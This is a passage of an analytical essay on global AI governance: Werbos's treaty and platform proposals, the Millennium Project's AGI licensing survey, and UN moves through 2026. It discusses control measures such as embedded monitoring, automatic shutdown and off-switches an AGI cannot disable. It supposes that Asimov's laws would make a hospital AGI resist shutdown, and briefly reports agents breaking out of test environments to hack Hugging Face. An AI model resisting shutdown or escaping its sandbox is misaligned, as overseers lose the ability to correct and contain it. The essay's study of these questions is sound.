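In political philosophy, a social contract is an agreement to accept common rules in return for protection. Werbos wanted the specification of the new platform to serve as a "cybersocial contract". Some of its rules would presumably be code, so that a program without permission could not reach a power station's controls. He wanted the contract to maximise the agility of both people and machines, meaning their ability to respond to unforeseen events.

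Treaties are hard to adapt quickly because governments can take years to amend and ratify them. Under the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, however, members can vote to tighten controls on chemicals already in the treaty, and the vote binds every member without a new round of ratification. Werbos's technical standards could be updated the same way, but someone would have to decide which changes were merely technical.

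Werbos used the name "Sustainable Intelligent Internet" for the larger goal before he proposed the treaty plan. In *Terrible news on out of control AI* (2021), he described it as a different kind of optimisation design, built to make full use of human potential, and wrote that nobody was advancing it in a mathematically sound way. He also called attempts to "control" highly intelligent systems "utterly unrealistic". In *Internet requirements for human survival and issues beyond our solar system* (2022), he added a core of privileged apps, with firewalls to stop failures from spreading, and called the design "a huge research challenge". The 2023 plan made it urgent to specify the platform, but Werbos had not yet solved that research problem.

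A platform of this kind needs a utility function, U, and on a single global platform the choice of U would affect almost everyone. The closest he came to saying who should set it was in 2020. Werbos (2020) praised an existing system, probably the electricity market, in which U comes from algorithms that "add up" what people want and not from "a central state body". In its simplest form this means:

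$$U = \sum_i w_i u_i$$

Here uᵢ is the value that person i puts on an outcome, and wᵢ is the weight that person receives. Suppose one policy is worth 10 to Ann and nothing to Ben or Carla, and another is worth 3 to all three. With equal weights, the first policy wins by 10 to 9. But a person's utility has no natural unit. If all of Ann's values were halved, she would make the same choices, even between gambles, but the second policy would win by 7.5 to 5.

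Someone therefore has to choose the scales and weights. A market weights people's wishes by money, so rich people count for more. Equal votes don't measure how strongly people feel. Registration also affects the total, because an algorithm can add up only registered people's wishes. In his plan, Werbos gives nobody the job of making these choices.

His later writing fills few of the gaps. In February 2024 Werbos called a lack of education in quantum physics the biggest barrier "by far" to spreading "a radical rebuilding of the internet". In June 2025 his colleague Amit Arora described a protocol through which AI agents could register and cooperate, and compared it to TCP/IP. Werbos asked in reply which actors, "HUMAN OR CYBER", would get to make suggestions about new agents, a question that applies equally to his own platform.

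### Inspection and cheating

Irakli Beridze of the UN's crime and justice institute shared Werbos's interest in disarmament. In the Phase 1 report he recommended studying the nuclear, chemical and biological weapons treaties, although he thought none could be copied directly. He considered trust the key, and wanted any treaty to include a way of verifying compliance that all parties accepted. He also wanted companies to be involved, as the chemical industry had been with the Chemical Weapons Convention.

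Werbos's tools would meet only part of this need. They might show that a chip has no backdoor, but not that nobody is using it to train a forbidden system. The Biological Weapons Convention shows the risk of weak verification. It has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a vast secret biological weapons programme after joining it.

Lambert Hogenhout, a data and technology official at the UN Secretariat, said AI is harder to inspect than nuclear material because nuclear work requires rare materials and special equipment, whereas people share AI methods openly and can build systems "more or less unnoticeably". There is also no clear line between peaceful and dangerous AI. He still thought an international agency could do some good.

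His point about secrecy fits some stages of AI development better than others. Training the largest models takes huge data centres, which inspectors could find. Finished models are much easier to hide because they are files, and inspectors can't count every copy of a file the way they can count missiles. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), companies were soon using Chinese models that can run on a user's own computer system and have abilities like those of Mythos, Anthropic's model with strong hacking skills.

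Stuart Russell's idea was the closest to Werbos's platform. He thought governments would eventually have to require chips that reject any program without a safety certificate, which would move inspection from the data centre into the chip. The two proposals complement each other, since a backdoor in Russell's hardware would let someone switch off the check. But certifying a neural network is difficult because, although the code that runs it may be short and easy to verify, its behaviour depends on billions of learned weights that nobody fully understands. Whoever issued the certificates would also have enormous power over what people could run.

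Ben Goertzel doubted that any of this would work. He expected governments to sign treaties and "just not obey them", and thought that real control of AGI would take "1984-style fascist enforcement", because a given level of intelligence would need fewer and fewer computers. His objection is strong against limits on what countries may build but weaker against shared defences, because a country that closes the holes in its own power grid benefits even if its rivals cheat. Cheating becomes tempting when the treaty requires a country to reveal the holes it has found in other people's systems. A government could adopt the secure platform at home, keep its secret ways into foreign networks, and still claim to comply.

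### The United States and China

In an email of 7 April 2023, shortly before he proposed the treaties, Werbos (2023) wrote that Xi Jinping had personally called for the joint, open development of tools against backdoors, but that recent announcements "cast great doubt" on Xi's interest in cooperating. He concluded that the West urgently needed to develop quantum AGI to keep the balance of power stable. A country can negotiate and compete at the same time, but a race encourages the secrecy that his open platform was meant to end. Werbos also feared that quantum AGI, if it came before the other parts of the new internet, would give too much power to people unable to use it well, but his plan includes no way to delay it until those parts are ready.

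Yoshua Bengio was more hopeful in the Phase 1 report. He expected China to negotiate, and pointed out that the superpowers had signed nuclear treaties during the Cold War. There has been one small success since then, in November 2024, when Xi and President Joe Biden agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement didn't require inspections or sharing security technology.

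Evidence from 2025 and 2026 is mostly discouraging. Krejsa (2025), in *Securing America's Energy Infrastructure*, told a House subcommittee that Chinese hackers had already infiltrated the ageing US energy system. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *April 30 2026 Hearing Transcript* (2026) includes an account of the Chinese group Salt Typhoon's years-long campaign against US government agencies. These intrusions strengthen Werbos's case that networks need better defences, but they also make it harder for the US to share its best defences with China.

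Some American analysts would distrust China even if it signed a treaty. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) published an argument that Beijing favours AI arms control because it intends to cheat while American law makes the United States comply. This is a hawkish reading of China's motives, but a treaty without verification would not address the concern. NonZero Newsletter reported in 2026 that former Biden administration officials had responded to AI models with strong hacking abilities by calling for a larger American lead. One of them, Chris McGuire, wrote that US and allied cybersecurity "depends on maximizing the US lead over China in AI".

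Werbos had become gloomier too. In *Imminent threat of human global suicide within a decade* (2025), he wrote that the US government "is not what it used to be" in these fields. He also alleged, without giving evidence, that a faction with Russian links had penetrated the Chinese military and was planning a war. He still believed Xi's own goals were sincere, but if he was right about the faction, a treaty with Xi might not bind its members.

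### A weakness that is not a backdoor

Encryption can also fail without anyone planting a backdoor. In 2022 two researchers in Belgium broke SIKE, a proposed encryption method meant to withstand quantum computers, in about an hour on a single processor core.

Werbos's tools against backdoors would probably miss such a weakness. They could confirm that a chip and its software do what their designers intended, but here the flaw is in the mathematics itself. A single backbone could increase the harm if every country relied on the same algorithm. He is right to emphasize agility, because operators of a shared platform would need to replace a broken algorithm quickly.

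SIKE was a candidate in a NIST competition that was open in the way Werbos wanted. NIST invited designs from around the world in 2016 and let anyone attack them, so the flaw became public before SIKE could become a standard. A government that found such a flaw in private might keep it secret and use it. Members of Werbos's treaty would need to agree how soon a country must tell its rivals about a flaw it finds in the shared backbone, and he proposed no rule for that.

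## The UN agency and licensing system that the study proposed

The Millennium Project's Phase 2 report of April 2024 deals mainly with procedures for checking an AGI before a company releases it, which Werbos's plan lacked. Its central proposal is a new UN AGI Agency that would certify how each country licenses AGI. National governments would issue the licences and do most of the enforcement.

### From proof of safety to shutdown

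The report sorts its rules into lists for developers, governments, the UN and users, so the order below is a reconstruction. Suppose a Brazilian company has built an AGI to manage medical supplies for hospitals.

1. The company gives an independent auditor proof that the system is safe and follows recognised values, such as those of UNESCO and the OECD.
2. The auditor examines the training material for bias and checks the company's security and staff vetting. The system must identify its output as AI, and it must not control its own power switch.
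3. Brazil's licensing agency issues a licence, using a procedure that the UN AGI Agency has certified.
4. Once hospitals are using the system, software embedded in it reports continuously to the regulators. The hospitals keep a log from which investigators can reconstruct any decision, and outside inspectors may arrive unannounced.
5. If the system does something unexpected, such as cancelling every order for one drug, the embedded software pauses it and starts an evaluation. If it breaks a rule of its licence, it shuts down automatically or a person turns it off.
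6. If the company keeps offending, the government and the UN agency can cut its supply of chips and electricity.

It is unclear how closely the UN would examine the company's system. In most of the report, the agency certifies national licensing procedures, but one requirement mentions "UN certification of a national license", which suggests that it would review every product. Civil aviation uses the lighter arrangement, and one survey participant recommended it as a model. National authorities certify aircraft and license pilots, while the International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits the authorities. The organization has no police, but the United States stops airlines from adding flights to its airports if their home country's oversight falls below the organization's standards. Countries could likewise refuse any AGI whose licence came from an uncertified procedure. This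 would put real pressure on Brazil if the United States, China and the European Union all took part, but much less if they did not.

Nobody can yet prove that a system like this is safe in general. One participant called "safety" too vague and proposed starting with formal proof that a system will not cross specific red lines, such as self-replication and advising terrorists on bioweapons. This is a narrower task, but "advising terrorists" is still very hard to express in mathematics. The training material is also too large for auditors to read in full. A trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models process, come to roughly 750 billion words, which would take one person 25,000 years to read at 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year. Auditors would have to rely on samples or on other AI systems, and would then need some assurance that these were reliable.

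Switching off an AGI that runs supplies for hundreds of hospitals could hurt patients, and an attacker might find a way to trigger the automatic shutdown. A participant who raised both dangers suggested switching off individual modules instead.

The licensing process also covers only nonmilitary AGI. If Brazil's army built the same system, it would need no licence. One participant expected AGI to emerge first from unregulated military research and spread from there, in which case the agency would not be regulating the developers who built it first.

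### What the Phase 2 survey measured

The project's researchers wrote 41 possible requirements and asked participants to score them. The report gives the share who chose 9 or 10 out of 10. These are the results for the main parts of the chain:

| Requirement | Share giving 9 or 10 |
|---|---|
| Proof of safety before certification | 57% |
| Audit of training material | 49% |
| National licensing procedures | 39% |
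| Continuous audit through embedded software | 29% |
| Unannounced inspections | 47% |
| Automatic shutdown after a violation | 65% |
| AGI cannot disable the human off-switch | 75% |

Participants cared most about being able to stop an AGI. Far fewer gave top marks to national licensing, on which the rest of the system depends. That doesn't mean most of them opposed it, because a count of top marks treats an 8 the same as a 1. The scores also mix what participants wanted with what they thought possible. One participant considered inspections and UN access to code sound ideas but gave them 8s because they doubted that the UN could carry them out. According to another comment, a 10 for monitoring signs of superintelligence was mostly meant to encourage discussion.

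The most awkward result is the 29 per cent support for embedded auditing, because an AGI, as the study defines it, can edit its own code. A check before release is not enough, since the program running in a hospital in March may differ from the one an auditor approved in January. Support was higher, at 44 per cent, for national procedures that include continuous audits. That item did not mention software linking every AGI to its regulators, so some participants may have objected to the link rather than the auditing, though the two items also differ in other ways.

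The project found its participants through its nodes and other contacts. Of the 338 people who signed in, 229 answered at least one question. That leaves 109 who answered none, but the report gives the number as 113. Later pages, including The Millennium Project's *Future AI* (2026), describe a survey of 335 people. That figure must include many who signed in but answered nothing.

About 39 per cent of participants were from Europe and 3 per cent from Africa. Of those who stated their gender, 76 per cent were men. The list of participants includes Stuart Russell, Glenn and some of Glenn's colleagues. Because participants could read one another's comments before answering, their answers were not independent.

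### Five models with little between them

Participants also rated the likely effectiveness of five models of global governance. The most popular was a TransInstitution, the project's term for a body run jointly by governments, companies, universities, civil groups and international organisations. Its narrow AI systems would each do one regulatory job and report to the people in charge. Another model would put the most powerful AI chips in a limited number of computing centres under international supervision, with equal access for every country in the treaty.

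| Model | Raters | High or very high | Low or very low |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransInstitution with narrow AI helpers | 179 | 51% | 20% |
| UN AGI Agency, with some tasks left to existing international bodies | 184 | 47% | 24% |
| Decentralised AGI that nobody owns | 187 | 45% | 25% |
| Internationally supervised chip centres | 180 | 42% | 36% |
| UN AI agency with separate divisions for narrow AI and AGI | 190 | 41% | 26% |

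The top two figures for high ratings are slightly inflated because the report adds percentages after rounding them. Ninety of 179 people favoured the TransInstitution, which is 50.3 per cent, and 85 of 184 favoured the UN agency, which is 46.2 per cent. This matters little beside the sampling error. For a random sample of 180 people, the 95 per cent margin of error on a share near one half is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{180}} \approx 0.073$$

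or about 7 points either way. Only 9 points separate the top model from the bottom one. Many of the same people probably rated all five, so their individual answers might separate the models more sharply, but the report gives only totals. These people also chose to take part, and the formula does not allow for that.

The ranking also depends on the measure. More than a third of raters thought the chip centres would have low or very low effectiveness, so the centres rank last by share of low ratings instead of fourth.

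The TransInstitution also had an advantage before respondents answered. The Phase 1 questionnaire, which Werbos reproduced on his blog, drpauljohn (2023), came with seven possible governance models from an earlier paper by Glenn. The notes on these models said that an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was probably too static, and that a decentralised TransInstitution "could be the most effective" but the hardest to establish. The project's nodes also recruited respondents who were probably more likely than others to know and like the idea.

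### Enforcement, privacy and bureaucracy

Many participants doubted that anyone could enforce the rules. One thought enforcement impossible as long as people can own computers privately. Another noted that inspectors had struggled with land mines and chemical weapons, which are at least physical objects. A third expected compulsory registration to make developers work in secret, and suggested offering early access to advanced chips and research to those who accept monitoring. This is one of the better ideas in the report because it gives developers a reason to cooperate, though it would do little to attract a company or government that already has the chips.

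Participants disagreed about the log of AGI use. One called it an open door to privacy violations. Another compared it to an aircraft's flight recorder, which made the causes of crashes much easier to find. Unlike a flight recorder, which covers a professional crew at work, the log could contain a patient's medical history or a conversation with a lawyer. The privacy risk depends largely on who may open the log and how long users must keep it, which the report doesn't specify.

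Others objected to the UN itself, calling its agencies bureaucratic, political and "dangerously slow", though one participant considered the UN the only feasible place for global AI governance. Another wanted an agency in which no country has a veto and every rule has an expiry date. Expiry dates would force the agency to reconsider outdated rules, but would also give opponents a regular chance to block good ones.

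### How the results compare with Werbos's answers

Werbos had wanted governance to be agile, and 56 per cent of participants gave top marks to an agency "agile enough to anticipate and adapt to changes in AGI". He had also looked to past disarmament talks, and 66 per cent gave top marks to deterring dangerous arms races. These results don't show that he influenced the survey, because the project's 2023 questionnaire, which he answered, already included questions about how governance could be flexible and how treaties could prevent an AGI arms race.

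Werbos had dismissed Asimov's laws of robotics as unsuited to systems that learn, but 60 per cent of participants gave top marks to respecting them. One participant agreed with Werbos, calling the laws a plot device that Asimov often parodied. The laws also conflict with the survey's most popular requirement, that an AGI be unable to disable its off-switch, which 75 per cent gave top marks. Asimov's robots must not let a person come to harm through inaction, and this duty outranks obedience. If the hospital AGI concluded that a shutdown would kill patients, the laws would require it to resist. If the same people scored both items, at least 35 per cent gave top marks to both.

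Only 28 per cent of respondents gave the highest rating to learning from the verification systems of the nuclear, chemical and biological weapons treaties. It was the least popular of the seven items in its group, but the executive summary puts it first among the recommendations for the UN. The rating doesn't measure support for Werbos's plan, which drew on the spirit of disarmament talks and said almost nothing about verification.

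None of the five models included Werbos's Security Council division or quantum AGI. The chip centres came closest to what he wanted. On 28 November 2023, while the survey was open, he warned in *Artificial General Intelligence AGI* of "HUGE dangers" if people developed quantum AGI in secret. He called for open development, with some of the leadership in "new international venues". An internationally supervised computing centre might be such a venue, but its main purpose in the survey was to restrict powerful hardware, and Werbos wanted to build more of it.

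The licensing chain would also be hard to apply to Werbos's quantum AGI. He had said in the study that quantum AGI "would already be an artificial super intelligence", and 59 per cent of participants gave the top rating to monitoring for signs of superintelligence and warning governments. A regulator following that rule could treat a working quantum AGI as an emergency. Werbos could reply that he meant a very intelligent system with the right goals built in, whereas the study's definition of superintelligence includes the loss of human control. A regulator would still need a way to tell which kind of system it was before anyone switched it on.

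Some unsigned comments in the report resemble Werbos's proposals. One participant wanted a military AI programme through the Security Council, and others wanted a UN quantum computing facility or research body. There is no basis for attributing these comments to Werbos, who is not on the list of participants. The participant who mentioned the Security Council also gave a different reason, that quantum computers will break current encryption, whereas Werbos argued that they would improve decisions. Another participant wanted developers to prove the safety of any technology that could help to build AGI, including quantum computing, which would make Werbos's plans harder to carry out.

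### From the survey to the United Nations

The Millennium Project soon began to lobby for the system. In a June 2024 briefing sheet, it asked for a national licensing law and for NIST to prepare simulations to test an AGI before it was licensed. In its *Open letter to the President of UNGA* (2024), which had 230 signatories, the project asked for a special session of the UN General Assembly and for a group of willing countries to draft a convention on AI, which could lead to a new agency.

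The Council of Presidents of the General Assembly, a group of former Assembly presidents, created an opening for the study's proposals when it called for a panel of AGI experts at a meeting in Seoul in 2024. The Council can advise the Assembly but not bind it. David Wood, one of the study's scenario authors, quotes the Council's declaration in *Governance of the transition to AGI* (2025), on his blog, dw2. The declaration defines AGI in almost the same words as the study. The study's influence on the declaration is much easier to trace than Werbos's influence on the survey.

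On 28 May 2025, The Millennium Project's *High-Level AGI Expert Panel makes recommendations for the United Nations* (2025) announced the report of a panel that Glenn chaired. The panel recommended an observatory to track AGI research and warn governments, an international certification system, and a framework convention with risk tiers and red lines. It asked only for a feasibility study of a UN AGI agency, a more cautious step than Phase 2, which had gone straight to designing the agency.

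Glenn returned to that design in his 2025 book on AGI governance, which combines the views of the 55 experts with recommendations, including a section on how a UN AGI agency might be structured and managed. The study's five scenarios, which range from failure to success, were in peer review that year. The Millennium Project included them in the combined report of August 2026.

By then Glenn had broadened the definition of AGI on which the licensing system depends. *Artificial General Intelligence* (Glenn, 2026), a set of slides for the Council of Presidents, divides AGI into three stages. Early AGI equals or surpasses people at diverse cognitive tasks, and Glenn noted that some people think it already exists. Systems that can rewrite their own code come only at the middle stage. A licensing law would have to choose between the original definition and this broader one, because today's best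 models might need a licence only under the broader one.

The slides date from May 2026, a year after the panel's report, and still list the next steps "for discussion". These include the special session, a resolution on the feasibility study, and a committee of the Inter-Parliamentary Union to write model licensing laws. Glenn also quotes Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's separate scientific panel on AI. Bengio regretted that that panel had no working group on AGI and said its members worried much more about current harms. He also said there was pushback against discussing loss of control.

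The scientific panel's first assessment, in July 2026, covered seven areas, including security and governance, according to UN News' *‘The science is here’* (2026). In September the panel described how OpenAI's agents had broken out of their test environments and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). This work overlaps with the proposed observatory's job of giving early warnings, but the panel grew out of a different UN process, the Global Digital Compact.

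Werbos had wanted to put his new permanent division in the Security Council. On 23 September 2026 the Council held a briefing, its first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned there that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". A day earlier, President Trump had rejected "any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI (Borenstein, 2026, *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*). Without the United States, a UN agency would have no power to license many of the world's leading AI developers.

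Glenn has been more hopeful. The Millennium Project's *Global AGI governance and the synthetic society* (2026) summarises a July 2026 interview in which he saw progress toward a UN-brokered agreement and quiet moves toward joint regulation by the United States and China. The Center on International Cooperation pointed to a narrow deal between the two countries on AI incidents that September, though this is much smaller than a licensing system.

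No UN body appears to have adopted any of the expert panel's four recommendations. Even modest proposals have split governments. On 25 November 2026 a UN committee approved a draft resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The United States and the European Union had objected to the draft, which would affirm the UN's role in bringing countries together to discuss non-military AI. A licensing agency would require them to accept UN scrutiny of their regulators.
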